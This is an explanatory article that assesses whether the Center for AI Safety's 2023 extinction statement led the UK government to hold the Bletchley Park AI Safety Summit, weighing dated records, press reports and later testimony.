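# The claim that the CAIS extinction statement led to the Bletchley summit

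## The claim and the events it connects

The British government held the AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, a former codebreaking base near London. Politicians, company executives and researchers met there to discuss "frontier AI", the government's term for the most capable general-purpose AI models. According to one account, the summit resulted from a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, published on 30 May 2023. The statement ranked the risk of human extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, responded to it in public, and his government announced the summit on 7 June.

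The dates are right, and eight days is a short gap. But the claim rests largely on the order of events, and a lot else happened in AI politics that spring.

### The extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety's extinction statement is a single 22-word sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..." Its force came mostly from its signatories. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists and both winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Other signatories included professors at Chinese universities, scholars of pandemics and nuclear technology, and a former president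 of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign. Kevin Roose's *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn* (2023) reported more than 350 signatures on the day of release, and the center's *Reducing societal-scale risks from AI* page now gives a figure above 700.

The idea for the statement came from David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Cambridge, who thought that one sentence could win broader agreement than a long letter. The organisers first showed it to a few prominent experts, including Hinton. Roose reported that it then reached several big AI labs, where some staff signed it. Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, described it to Roose as a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had previously voiced their worries only in private.

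Hendrycks also said the sentence named no remedy because he wanted to unite people who disagreed about which risks were worst and what to do about them. He thought that a menu of 30 possible interventions "dilutes the message". Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, had named a remedy in its March pause letter, which asked for a six-month halt in training the most powerful AI systems. That letter drew more than 1,000 early signatures but few from the leading labs. The heads of those labs signed the extinction statement, but it said very little. *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'*, from the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, criticized it for leaving out what the risks were, how severe the signatories thought them, how to reduce them and who should do it.

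The CAIS statement did not call for a summit or mention Britain. In the press release, Hendrycks went further, writing that reducing the risk "will require global action" and citing cooperation over nuclear weapons as a precedent. This could easily have given a Downing Street adviser the idea of an international conference. But the adviser could also have got the idea from OpenAI. The week before, Altman and two colleagues had proposed an international AI safety body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency.

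### Sunak's response and the summit

Sunak spoke to broadcasters about the warning on Tuesday 30 May, the day CAIS published it. He also shared the statement on Twitter by 31 May, writing "The government is looking very carefully at this." STV News' *Sunak 'looking very carefully' at risk of extinction posed by AI* reports both remarks. He told the broadcasters that people would worry about reports of "an existential risk like pandemics or nuclear wars", and that he wanted to reassure them. He said he had met the heads of the major AI companies the week before to discuss guardrails and regulation. He had raised AI with other leaders at the G7 summit in Japan and would raise it again with President Biden in Washington the following week.

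Sunak plainly knew about the statement, and he repeated its comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. But nearly everything he offered as reassurance predated the statement. The company meeting and the G7 had already taken place, and the Washington trip was already scheduled. He did not mention a summit. He said that Britain could play a "leadership role" by working with companies and "with countries around the world", which is equally consistent with officials having already drafted a plan and with there being no plan.

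The announcement of 7 June, which coincided with the Washington trip, was that Britain would host a global summit on AI safety later that year. The UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) describes the November meeting as the "first of its kind", held to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI. On the summit's opening day, 28 countries and the European Union agreed a non-binding communiqué, the Bletchley Declaration.

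### Who makes the claim

Hardly anyone claims outright that the CAIS extinction statement led to the Bletchley summit. CAIS had the most to gain from saying so, but it makes broader claims in its review of the year, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28* (2023). It credits the statement with moving extinction risk "firmly within the Overton window", the range of publicly acceptable opinions, and says that the statement "significantly affected the thinking of top leaders in the US and UK". As evidence it cites Sunak's reply, the White House press secretary's answer to a question about the statement, and a speech in which Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in full.

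The same newsletter mentions the summit under a different heading. CAIS says there that it was one of the main technical advisers on the summit's science track to the taskforce, the British government team that studied and tested frontier AI. The newsletter discusses the statement and the summit a few paragraphs apart but does not connect them, even though it ends with an appeal for donations. If CAIS staff believed that the statement had brought about the summit, it is odd that they left this out. Perhaps they were being tactful towards a government they were advising. The omission is weak evidence against the strongest form of the claim. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024) mentions neither the statement nor Bletchley, but it reviews a different year, so this is little evidence either way.

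Krueger has not claimed credit for the summit either. Testifying to a Canadian parliamentary committee, he called 2023 a "watershed moment" and said that he had initiated the statement. He mentioned neither Sunak nor the summit, and he stressed that the world was still not taking the steps it needed to take. In *Rogue AI is already here*, an opinion piece for Fortune, Krueger (2026) wished that the world had listened to the experts' warning in 2023 and wrote, "It didn't." He was in a good position to know about the British side, having been a research director on the founding team of what is now the UK AI Security Institute, the taskforce's successor. But he now wants a global shutdown of advanced AI development, so he could believe that his statement produced a summit and still feel that nobody had listened. His silence is therefore weak evidence about whether the statement led to the summit.

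The Washington Post's reporters came closer to the claim in an article on the eve of the summit, which also appeared as ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023). They wrote that policymakers were "in a state of panic" when Sunak announced his plans in June. The next sentence is about the hundreds of scientists and executives who had signed the one-sentence letter, and the article soon describes Sunak promoting his summit at the White House "days after the letter's release". Most readers will come away thinking that the letter produced the summit, though the reporters never wrote that it did. Dragos Tudorache, who helped to lead the European Parliament's work on AI and whom they quoted further down, traced Sunak's alarm to the March pause letter. Until then, he said, "everyone was asleep at the wheel" in Britain. The reporters also cited observers who saw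 the summit as a bid for influence after Brexit, with an economic motive.

The nearest thing to an explicit causal claim is also about the March pause letter. Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised it, told The Guardian (2023) six months later that it had "had more impact than I thought it would", and pointed to hearings in the US Senate and the coming summit in Britain. He argued that the letter had made it socially acceptable to voice fears about AI, and that politicians had then begun to ask hard questions. Tegmark was judging the effect of his own letter, and CAIS gives almost exactly the same explanation for the influence of the extinction statement. The two documents were published two months apart, and an organiser of each credits his own with making the subject respectable, so the order of events cannot show which of them influenced the British government, if either did.

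Other writers connect the statement and the summit even more loosely. Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't* (2023) mentions the summit after a passage on how the March pause letter had helped to normalise deep fears about AI, but uses no causal word to link them. Reporting from Bletchley for the Associated Press, Kinnard (2023) refers only to "some scientists" who warn of a risk to humanity's existence. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for the watchdog group AlgorithmWatch, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that AI companies talk about extinction to draw attention away from present harms. A summit prompted by the extinction statement would have supported his argument, but he uses von der Leyen's speech in September 2023 as his example.

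Few printed sources state the claim explicitly. It is mostly implied, by timelines that include both events or by adjacent sentences that mention them. This makes the claim hard to test, because readers can interpret an implied claim as strongly or as weakly as they like.

### Three versions of the claim

People might mean three different things by this claim. It helps to separate them because evidence such as a planning paper from early May could disprove one without affecting another.

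The strong version of the claim is that there would have been no summit without the extinction statement. This is a claim about what would have happened otherwise, so it is not enough to show that Sunak read the statement, or even that it worried him. The best support would be papers from the time, or testimony from someone involved in the decision, showing that on 30 May nobody in government was considering a summit and that the statement led them to consider one. The claim would be much weaker if someone had proposed a summit before that date, and false if the government had already decided to hold one. It would also be false if other pressures, such as the March pause letter, the talks with the companies and Sunak's wish for a role after Brexit, would have been enough to bring about the summit. In that case, the statement might have added to the pressure without being necessary.

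The timing version is a weaker claim. It holds that the statement made the summit come sooner or made it easier to announce, which could be true even if officials had been working on the idea for weeks. It would gain support if an official recalled, for example, that hesitant colleagues or American counterparts gave way once the heads of three AI labs had signed. Evidence that something else fixed the date would count against it. The obvious candidate is the Washington visit, since prime ministers like to have something to announce at the White House and Sunak was already talking about the visit on the day the statement came out. The eight-day gap between the statement and the announcement is short enough to suggest a reaction, but it is also rather short for a government to think up a global summit and sound out its allies. The claim that the statement made the summit easier to announce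 is close to untestable without testimony from people involved, because almost any alarming news about AI would have had the same effect.

In the framing version, the statement helped turn the summit's agenda and language towards extreme risks. Britain could have devoted the same two days to bias and lost jobs, which were closer to the White House's concerns that autumn. Testing this version means comparing texts. The government's white paper of March 2023 set out principles such as safety, transparency and fairness. Evidence that ministers began to speak of extinction, or to compare AI with pandemics and nuclear war, only after 30 May would support the framing version, and direct quotation of the statement would support it more. It would lose support if ministers had already been talking that way in April, or if the summit's own texts avoided the subject.

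The framing version would also weaken if officials had some other reason for choosing their subject. Joe White, Britain's technology envoy to the United States, said in the article that ITPro Today carried that Sunak had focused on existential risk to avoid duplicating work in other forums such as the G7. That may well be true, but it does not exclude the framing version. A government looking for a subject that other forums were not covering would still need one it could raise without embarrassment, and the signatures of Hinton, Bengio and three chief executives could have helped with that.

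## What the dated record shows

The order of events in 2023 is not in dispute, because the British government published dated records of most of what it did on AI that year. It is harder to tell how much of the summit the government had already planned, or at least intended, when CAIS published the extinction statement.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late March | The Future of Life Institute publishes the March pause letter |
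| 29 March | The British government publishes its white paper on AI regulation |
| April | The government announces the taskforce, with an initial £100 million |
| 19–21 May | G7 leaders discuss AI in Hiroshima |
| 24 May | Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| 26 May | The Guardian reports that Sunak wants an international agreement on AI |
| 30 May | CAIS publishes the extinction statement; the White House announces Sunak's visit |
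| 3 June | The Times reports that Sunak is considering a global AI watchdog in London |
| 7 June | The government announces the summit |
| 8 June | Sunak meets Biden at the White House |
| 10 August | The government names two people to prepare the summit |
| 24 August | The government announces the date and venue |

### Before 30 May

In March the UK government was trying to sound relaxed about AI. Its white paper set out a "pro-innovation" approach that emphasised innovation over regulation. According to the magazine Dazed, the technology department was tweeting "Think AI is scary? It doesn't have to be!" The pause letter came out at almost the same time. Its signatories, who included Elon Musk and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, warned of "profound risks to society and humanity". A reporter quoted those words to the White House in Fox News' *White House responds to concerns about AI development*.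 On 29 March, Politico combined the two stories in the headline "UK goes light-touch on AI as Elon Musk sounds the alarm", which the Institute for Government, a London think tank, later cited.

The letter may still have influenced ministers, since no department rewrites a white paper in a few days. But the white paper's date gives a starting point, and whatever persuaded Sunak to hold a summit on AI safety probably happened in the ten weeks between 29 March and 7 June. The extinction statement was public for only the last eight days of that period.

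The taskforce came early in that period. It was partly industrial policy, meant to help Britain build and use AI as well as make it safe. In the UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, ministers compared it to the Covid Vaccine Taskforce and said it would lead research on AI safety. The £100 million came before the extinction statement, so the statement cannot be why the government began spending on AI safety.

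In mid-May Sunak discussed AI with other leaders at a Council of Europe summit, then flew to Japan for the G7. There he told reporters that companies must develop AI "safely and securely and with guardrails in place". Bloomberg reported the remark in *Sunak Strikes Cautious Tone on AI in Call for G-7 Regulation* (2023), twelve days before the extinction statement. Gizmodo Australia reported that AI was on the G7's agenda for the first time, at the request of Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. The leaders told their ministers to set up the "Hiroshima AI process", a series of discussions on generative AI, by the end of the year. It was unclear what standards would come of it, according to American University's *Four Questions on AI Global Governance Following the G7 Hiroshima Summit* (2023).

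Britain had also been seeking talks with Washington for some time. Fox News, drawing on a Politico report from March, wrote that the Biden administration had "quietly rebuffed" repeated British requests for more dialogue on AI standards. So British officials wanted a role in international AI policy before the first open letter, or at the latest around the time it appeared.

The most important document from before 30 May is the UK government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement that Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic issued after they met on 24 May. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", and "possible avenues for international collaboration on AI safety and regulation". Sunak told them that AI safety would increasingly be an international endeavour and that Britain was well placed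 to lead discussion of what guardrails the world needed. He presented this as a continuation of what the G7 had agreed a few days earlier.

This nearly describes the summit, where governments and companies discussed extreme risks from AI with Britain in the chair, but it does not mention a summit. Sunak may have had a plan that was not ready to announce, or he may have had no plan. Either way, CAIS did not introduce Downing Street to the idea of existential risk from AI, because the prime minister had put his name to the words six days before.

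The three company heads who met Sunak on 24 May all signed the extinction statement, which reached several AI labs before it was published on 30 May. They may have known about it when they met him, and may even have signed it already. If so, the government may have heard the signatories' case before the statement came out. But this does not support the strong version of the claim, because if the three chief executives persuaded Sunak in person, they would have done so whether or not CAIS had also collected their signatures.

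Two days after the meeting, on 26 May, The Guardian reported that Sunak was pressing allies for an international agreement on how to develop AI, which could lead to a new global regulator. This did not amount to a decision to hold a summit, because a government can pursue an agreement through the G7 or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that already had its own AI principles. Still, a conference is the usual way to begin when a government does not control the existing bodies. An adviser who read the Guardian's report in the last week of May could have thought of holding one without the CAIS statement.

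### The eight days

On the morning of 30 May the White House announced that Biden would receive Sunak on 8 June. At that day's briefing, which Rev (2023) transcribed, the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, listed the topics as Ukraine, energy security, climate, the economy and Northern Ireland. She did not mention AI, but Sunak told broadcasters the same day that he would raise it.

AI may have mattered more to Sunak than to his host, and Jean-Pierre's list may have been the standard one. That is more likely than the statement having pushed AI on to the agenda, which would have had to happen within hours. The visit also gave Downing Street a deadline of 8 June for anything Sunak wanted to announce there.

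Newspapers began reporting the plans within days. On Saturday 3 June, The Times reported that Downing Street was considering a global AI authority in London, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency in Vienna. Eastern Mirror's *UK PM Rishi Sunak planning global AI watchdog* (2023), an agency story, said the plans were "at an early stage". Another press report from about the same time, *Rishi to outline his vision for Britain to take the world lead*, said Sunak wanted both a watchdog and an international summit. The surviving summary of that report, on a discussion forum, is undated but places Altman's meeting with Sunak "last week". Since they met on Wednesday 24 May, the report should date from the week of the extinction statement, no later than Sunday 4 June.

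If the dating is right, the interval is much shorter, because someone in government was telling reporters about a summit at most five days after CAIS published its statement. By 6 June, Fox News had relayed a fuller account from Politico, citing two Whitehall officials and a government adviser. It described a meeting of "like-minded" allies in London, an idea that had reportedly come up at the Downing Street talks on 24 May. The same article mentioned a third proposal, a "CERN for AI", named after the international physics laboratory near Geneva. The Wilson Center's *Sunak Meets with Biden* called the package a "grand plan" and put the summit in the autumn.

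Of these ideas, the government announced only the summit on 7 June, and did not mention a watchdog or a laboratory. A prime minister can announce a summit more or less on his own, while a watchdog needs other countries to accept its authority and a laboratory needs a great deal of money. The leaks seem to have come from officials who had settled on British leadership in AI as the theme of the Washington trip and were still deciding what to announce. The extinction statement may have helped them decide, but a newspaper warning about human extinction seems, if anything, a better argument for a watchdog than for a summit.

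The UK government's announcement, *UK to host first global summit on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), refers to the statement without naming CAIS or using the word "extinction". Its third paragraph says that "dozens of leading experts" had warned the week before that AI could "endanger humanity in similar ways to pandemics or nuclear weapons". "Dozens" was a large undercount, but the comparison with pandemics and nuclear weapons makes clear which warning the government meant.

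The officials gave a different reason for acting. They wrote that AI was developing very fast and that this called for "agile leadership"; "that is why the UK is taking action". The sentence about the experts comes after this, with no "because" or "therefore" to connect them. Further down, they wrote that the summit would build on discussions at the G7, the OECD and the Global Partnership on AI, another intergovernmental group. They also recalled the meeting with the three companies in May. A reader who knew only this press release would conclude that the summit grew out of a month of diplomacy, and that the extinction statement was a recent and useful illustration of why it mattered.

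Press releases are poor evidence of motive, because a government that called a summit out of alarm at an open letter would probably still credit its own diplomacy. The order of paragraphs in the release therefore cannot settle whether the statement led to the summit. The release does prove that the statement affected how the government announced the summit, since officials can only have written that sentence after 30 May.

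Sunak was less guarded the next day at a press conference with Biden, where he brought up the warning twice (*The President's News Conference With Prime Minister Rishi Sunak*, Biden, 2023). In his prepared remarks, he said that the pioneers of AI had "warned us about the scale of the challenge, as well as the opportunity". Two sentences later, he said that he and Biden had agreed to work together on AI safety, and he went straight on to the summit. Laura Barrón-López of PBS then mentioned the "warning letter" and asked how regulating AI would go any better than global efforts on climate change. Sunak first cited his conversation with Biden in Hiroshima and the company meetings that each of them had held. He returned to the letter only at the end of his answer, saying that it "kind of reminded us that we do need to work urgently".

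This is the best evidence in the public record for the timing version of the claim, but it fits poorly with the strong version. People are reminded of things they already know, and Sunak traced the substance of the policy to meetings held before the statement. He did credit the letter with urgency, which one would expect to bring an announcement forward. But he was replying to a reporter who had raised the letter herself, and it would have been odd to tell her that it had made no difference. He also had other reasons to hurry. Opening London Tech Week four days later, Sunak (2023), in *PM London Tech Week speech*, said Britain must "act quickly" if it wanted to remain one of the world's tech capitals.

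The British government's official account of the White House meeting, *PM and President Biden of the USA meeting* (2023), has a paragraph on safe and responsible AI but doesn't mention the extinction statement. It doesn't mention the summit either, so the omission is very weak evidence against the claim.

The government probably did not come up with the summit from scratch between 30 May and 7 June, since governments rarely work that fast outside an emergency. In those six working days, officials would have had to think of the idea, get the prime minister's approval, sound out the Americans and draft an announcement. They also collected supporting quotations from Hassabis, Amodei, and executives at Microsoft and the British AI firm Faculty. If newspapers had already reported the plan by 4 June, officials had even less time to come up with it.

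A government can announce a summit quickly if it leaves the planning until afterwards, and to some extent Sunak's government did. When it announced the summit on 7 June, it had no venue, no guest list and no date beyond "this autumn". Nine weeks later it named Matt Clifford, a technology investor, and Jonathan Black, a former diplomat, to lead the preparations (The Express Tribune, *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit*, 2023). That day the law firm Akin Gump told its clients that many people doubted the summit would happen on time. Akin Gump's *UK "Global AI Summit" Update* (2023) listed open questions that included who in government was in charge, what the summit should produce and whether China could come. The government did not settle on Bletchley Park and the first two days of November until 24 August, eleven weeks after the announcement (UK government, *Iconic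 Bletchley Park to host UK AI Safety Summit in early November*). By then officials had stopped mentioning the experts' warning, although they still cited the G7 and the OECD.

The short gap between the CAIS statement and the summit announcement is a weaker argument against the strong version of the claim than it first appears, because a promise to hold some sort of summit in the autumn does not take long to write. The joint statement of 24 May and the report that Sunak was already pressing allies for an agreement are better evidence. They show that most of the thinking came before the CAIS statement, however quickly the announcement followed.

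The lack of preparation also slightly supports the timing version. The extinction statement had put AI on the front pages, and the government may have announced the summit before it was ready so that it could use the attention. But the visit to Washington explains the haste just as well, and it also explains the exact day, which the statement does not. The statement could still have affected the announcement in smaller ways that a dated press release would not show. Eight days was ample time for it to give officials a topical opening or to quiet a colleague who thought the subject too much like science fiction.

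There was hardly any change of mind in domestic policy. Just after the statement, Hayward (2023), in *Why Rishi Sunak is wary of regulating AI*, still described the government as "keenly light touch" and reluctant to legislate for the industry or create a new regulator. On the day of the announcement, Sanchez Graells (2023), in *The UK wants to export its model of AI regulation*, thought that Sunak "appears to be quickly shifting position", and mentioned the CAIS statement as part of the background. But the shift was mostly in what Sunak proposed to other countries. The Institute for Government noted that in a speech shortly before the summit he was still saying that Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate". If the statement had frightened ministers into a new view of AI, one might have expected some new rules at home, although a minister could sincerely fear extinction and still think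 national rules were useless against it.

### Washington and Brussels

The statement reached other governments too, but nobody in Washington called a summit. The White House responded on the day of publication, 30 May, much as it had to the March pause letter. In March Jean-Pierre had pointed to the administration's "blueprint for an AI bill of rights" from the previous October. This time, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, the White House said that realising AI's benefits made it "imperative to mitigate both the current and potential risks". The administration had already launched several AI initiatives in May, including policies for the government's own use of AI and first steps towards a national strategy. On 1 June Biden told graduates of the Air Force Academy that AI could "overtake human thinking". The following week a bipartisan group of senators announced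 three private briefings on AI for their colleagues.

The European Commission did not call a summit either. Von der Leyen had asked for guardrails on AI at the G7, before the statement, and did not quote the statement in a speech until September. At the end of May, EU and US officials were discussing AI rules in Sweden at their joint council on trade and technology, which Britain was not part of after Brexit. BNN Bloomberg's *Sunak to Pitch Leading AI Role for UK* reported that critics saw Britain's absence as a sign of its reduced influence.

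Three governments read the statement and only one held a summit, so the statement was not enough on its own to cause one. Nobody claims that it was, and it could still have been a cause. The strong version of the claim holds that the statement was necessary. Testing that would require knowing what the British government would have done without the statement, and the other two governments can't show this because they received the same warning.

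The United States, the EU and Britain also differed in ways that matter more than their reactions to the statement. The United States was home to most of the leading companies and could summon their chief executives. The EU was writing its AI Act, a binding law. Britain had neither advantage, so a summit was worth more to it. After Britain announced its summit on 7 June, there was little point in anyone else proposing one. Biden said the next day that he was "looking to Great Britain to lead that effort this fall". The United States and the EU therefore had only the same eight days as Britain, from the statement's release to 7 June, to announce a summit of their own.

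## What people involved have said

The best testimony for the claim appeared more than a year after the summit, in Billy Perrigo's TIME article *Inside the U.K.’s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). It describes Sunak's meeting with the three company heads on 24 May 2023. After polite talk about what AI could do for the British economy, Sunak surprised his visitors by saying he wanted to discuss the risks. According to two people with knowledge of the meeting, he asked why they had signed what he saw as a "worrying declaration" that AI was as risky as pandemics or nuclear war. He also invited them to the AI Safety Summit, which, Perrigo writes, Britain "was planning to host that November".

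If this is right, Sunak raised the extinction statement and the summit in the same conversation. No one else has linked the two so closely in his thinking. However, CAIS did not publish the statement until 30 May, six days after the meeting.

### The unpublished declaration

Perrigo places the meeting a month after the government set up the taskforce and about three weeks before Sunak's speech at London Tech Week on 12 June. That timing fits 24 May, so he cannot mean a later meeting.

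A declaration that all three men had signed, and that compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, can only be the CAIS statement. The March pause letter was already public, but none of the three had signed it. OpenAI's proposal for an international safety body came out that same week, but of the three only Altman had put his name to it.

Sunak may have seen the statement early. It was already circulating in the labs before CAIS published it, and an adviser with friends at one of the companies could have passed on the text. When Sunak spoke to broadcasters on 30 May, he mentioned the meeting but did not say he had asked the signatories about this warning. Saying so would have been reassuring, but he would then have had to explain how he knew about it before everyone else.

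If Sunak saw the statement before it was published, the eight days between its publication and the summit announcement would matter much less, because he would have had longer to react. But this would add little support to the strong version of the claim. In Perrigo's account, the government was already planning the summit when Sunak asked his question. The statement could have caused that plan only if he had read it even earlier, probably as a draft, and nobody has said that he did. The usual story is also that a public warning prompted the summit. If Sunak was already inviting people on 24 May, that story is wrong even if he had a copy of the statement by then.

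Perrigo's sources may instead have merged two events. They were recalling a meeting up to twenty months old. By then it was well known that all three visitors had signed the statement, and someone who remembered Sunak pressing them about catastrophe could easily have added the statement to that memory, even though it came out the following week. Two sources are more reliable than one, but people who have discussed the same meeting can come to share a mistake.

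Perrigo also writes that Sunak secured a promise from each company at that meeting to give the government early access to its models. TIME's profile of Matt Clifford, who later helped to prepare the summit, dates those deals to June, though that may be when they were announced. Still, the statement, the summit and the access deal became public on three different days over the next three weeks, so it seems unlikely that one meeting covered them all.

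The mention of November certainly involves some hindsight, since even the 7 June announcement gave no month. Perrigo may have added the month only to help his readers, as he explicitly attributes only the question about the declaration to his two sources. But if the whole invitation is hindsight, the claim is more plausible. Sunak could have asked about the statement on 24 May, with no summit yet planned, and decided to hold one because of what he heard.

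That is the only arrangement of Perrigo's details in which the statement comes early enough to have caused the summit. It requires accepting the detail that conflicts with the known dates and rejecting the one that other reports support. It seems most likely that people merged separate memories, though an early sighting is plausible. If they did merge them, the article shows that people around the meeting later associated the statement with Sunak's worries about AI, but it offers little evidence about why he called a summit.

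### Sunak's own account

Sunak gave his account in June 2026 in *AI's Mythos Moment*, an episode of Microsoft president Brad Smith's podcast, Tools and Weapons. When Smith asked what had inspired the summit, Sunak replied that "a particular moment" had led to it, namely the Downing Street meeting with the three company heads.

He recalled them telling him that the technology was improving so quickly that it had surprised even them, and that it would bring risks he would have to deal with while in office. He thought about this overnight and told his staff the next day, "We need to do something about this." He said that world leaders had the G7 and the G20, but AI needed its own forum. Companies would also have to attend, he said, because they were developing the technology, whereas governments had developed nuclear weapons.

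Sunak did not mention the extinction statement or any other public warning when he explained where the idea for the summit came from. Taken literally, his account means he decided on a summit on Thursday 25 May 2023, five days before CAIS published the statement. This fits the Guardian's report of 26 May that he was pressing allies for an international agreement. It also roughly fits what Politico's sources said in early June, that the idea of a summit had come up at the talks.

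These accounts disagree about when the idea arose. Perrigo says Sunak brought the plan to the meeting, Politico's sources said it came up there, and Sunak remembers thinking of it afterwards. But they differ by only a day or so, and all of them put the idea before 30 May. Politico's account is especially useful because it dates from within two weeks of the meeting, when memories had had little time to fade. The accounts may not be fully independent, since Sunak's staff could have supplied more than one of them. Even so, the strong version of the claim is hard to defend unless all of them date the idea too early.

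Sunak and Perrigo also disagree about who brought up the risks. Perrigo's sources remember Sunak surprising the executives by asking about them, while Sunak remembers the executives coming to warn him. The UK government's joint statement after the meeting lists the risks they discussed but not who raised them. Chloe Smith, then the technology secretary, was also at the meeting and might be able to settle the disagreement.

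The disagreement matters because, if Sunak was already worried when he arrived, his worry had an earlier source. That could have been an advance copy of the extinction statement, but it could also have been the March pause letter, his officials or the G7 discussions he had just returned from.

Sunak is closer to the decision than any other witness, but he has an interest in how the story is told. He now advises Microsoft and Anthropic, and he was telling Microsoft's president a story in which the head of Anthropic responsibly volunteers a warning. AI is also a large part of his record in office. Elliott, in *Rishi Sunak On AI*, a 2026 interview for PoliticsHome, writes that Sunak "has emerged with something of a legacy" from it. It would suit him better to have acted on a private conversation and a night's reflection than on a petition from a San Francisco nonprofit. He conceded the general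 problem himself when he said "I would say this, wouldn't I?" while discussing Anthropic's conduct later in the podcast.

He was also recalling events from three years before, and his dates are imprecise. He places his push for a summit in "early '23", although the meeting he credits took place in late May. The question here depends on the timing of events less than a week apart, so "the next day" is weak evidence unless other evidence supports it.

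The podcast is also somewhat relevant to the timing version of the claim. Sunak recalled "a little bit of pushback internally", which he compared to the civil servants in the comedy *Yes, Prime Minister* telling their minister that he was being brave. The doubts he described were practical. His staff worried about organising a global summit on a new subject in six months. Signatures from Hinton, Bengio and three company heads might have overcome some hesitation about holding the summit, but they would not have made it easier to organise.

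When Sunak explained on the podcast how the plan got past those doubts, he credited his own promise to champion it and the support of Biden, von der Leyen and the companies. He did not mention the extinction statement, though it would have been easy to do so. But his remark at the White House that the warning had "kind of reminded us" to hurry is better evidence of its effect on him than this omission three years later. His podcast account therefore neither refutes the timing version of the claim nor adds support for it.

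### Clifford and the models of 2024

Clifford gave a different kind of explanation to MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 8 November 2023, six days after the summit ended. The transcript is titled *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). The chair, Greg Clark, asked how the summit had defined safety, and Clifford began by explaining why Sunak had called the summit.

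Clifford said that AI had reached an "inflection point" and that governments were in "the calm before the storm". OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured cost of about $60 million. Clifford expected OpenAI and other companies to release models in 2024 with 10 to 100 times as much investment. More investment tended to produce more capable models, but nobody, including the developers, could predict what a particular model would be able to do. Companies would then release these models to a very wide range of users, some of them malicious.

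Clifford's argument explains why the summit had to happen in 2023. The extinction statement does not, because its signatories asked governments to make extinction risk a priority but gave them no deadline. Clifford's argument gave them one, which made speed more important than ambition. He told the MPs that if someone had asked his team in the summer whether getting AI safety on to the international agenda would be enough, they would probably have said yes.

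Neither the witnesses nor the MPs mentioned the extinction statement during the hearing, which ran to 103 questions. The omission is limited evidence against the claim, because nobody asked where Sunak had got the idea of a summit, and nobody mentioned the March pause letter either. Several MPs worried that the government was neglecting present harms such as bias, so Clifford, who took care to say that "this is not a doom and gloom story", had little reason to remind them of a letter about extinction.

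He was also somewhat removed from the original decision to hold the summit. The government did not appoint him until after it had announced the summit, and he told the committee that he had arrived in the technology department only ten weeks earlier. He was familiar with the government's thinking, since TIME's profile credits him with helping to design the taskforce in the spring. But he gave the MPs the organisers' case for the summit as it stood by the autumn, which may have differed from the original reasons for holding it.

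Clifford's explanation barely changed over several months, though that consistency doesn't show it was correct. Shortly before the summit, he made the same argument about the next generation of models in PoliticsHome's *Britain can become a leader in AI safety* (2023), again without mentioning the extinction statement. In March 2024 he told ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast on technology and China, that much of what happened in 2023 came from Sunak's belief in "a limited window of time to act". He said Sunak had also thought Britain "small and nimble enough" to do what other AI powers could not.

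Clifford's evidence counts for more on one detail. He told the MPs that, in the summer, Sunak had observed that existing systems had capabilities that "surprised their creators". Two and a half years later, Sunak recalled the three company heads telling him on 24 May that the technology's progress had surprised them. Clifford gave his evidence less than six months after that meeting, while Sunak was still prime minister, so Sunak is unlikely to have made up this part of the story to benefit the companies he now advises. The remark could have been a stock line in Downing Street, but it probably still originated with the companies, since they were the most likely to report their own surprise.

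Emran Mian, the senior technology official who testified beside Clifford, said that the same officials and ministers worked on the G7's AI process and set up the summit. He was answering a question about duplication and had an interest in making the government sound coordinated. But if he was right, the summit grew out of work they were already doing before the extinction statement came out.

Henry de Zoete and Ian Hogarth could probably say more than Clifford about the origin of the summit. De Zoete was Sunak's adviser on AI until July 2024, and the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* credits him with leading Britain's approach, including the summit. Hogarth, who chaired the taskforce, told TIME that no company or country could deal with AI safety alone, which is a reason for having a summit but doesn't explain how this one began. A dated email from any of these people would be better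 evidence than all of the recollections combined.

### The March letter, the G7 and British interests

Dragos Tudorache, a European legislator, traced Sunak's alarm to the March pause letter. He seems to be right about the date, because Sunak was calling for guardrails by the middle of May. But Tudorache was watching from Brussels, and the extinction statement also came after the March letter. He was also critical of the British approach, telling reporters in an article carried by ITPro Today that it made no sense to see a substantial risk from AI and then "do nothing about it". He was finishing a large AI law, so he may well have liked to portray the British as slow to act. His remark is decent evidence that Sunak's tone had changed before 30 May, but we can't infer much from it about the cause.

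Joe White, the British technology envoy, said that Sunak had chosen existential risk to avoid duplicating the G7's work. This explains only the choice of subject for the summit, and Britain could have had the same reason whether or not the extinction statement existed. White was speaking just after the G7 had released a code of conduct for AI companies and Biden had signed an executive order on AI, when reporters were asking why Britain and the United States had different priorities. A diplomat in that position would be likely to give this explanation.

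Existing work on AI probably did neglect safety. Clifford told the MPs that the G7, the G20, the OECD and the United Nations, among others, were already discussing AI, and that the summit's achievement was to put safety at the centre. Mian told them that the existing regulators could handle most uses of AI and that "the gap has been on the safety side". The government could have found this gap by reading other bodies' agendas, without the open letter.

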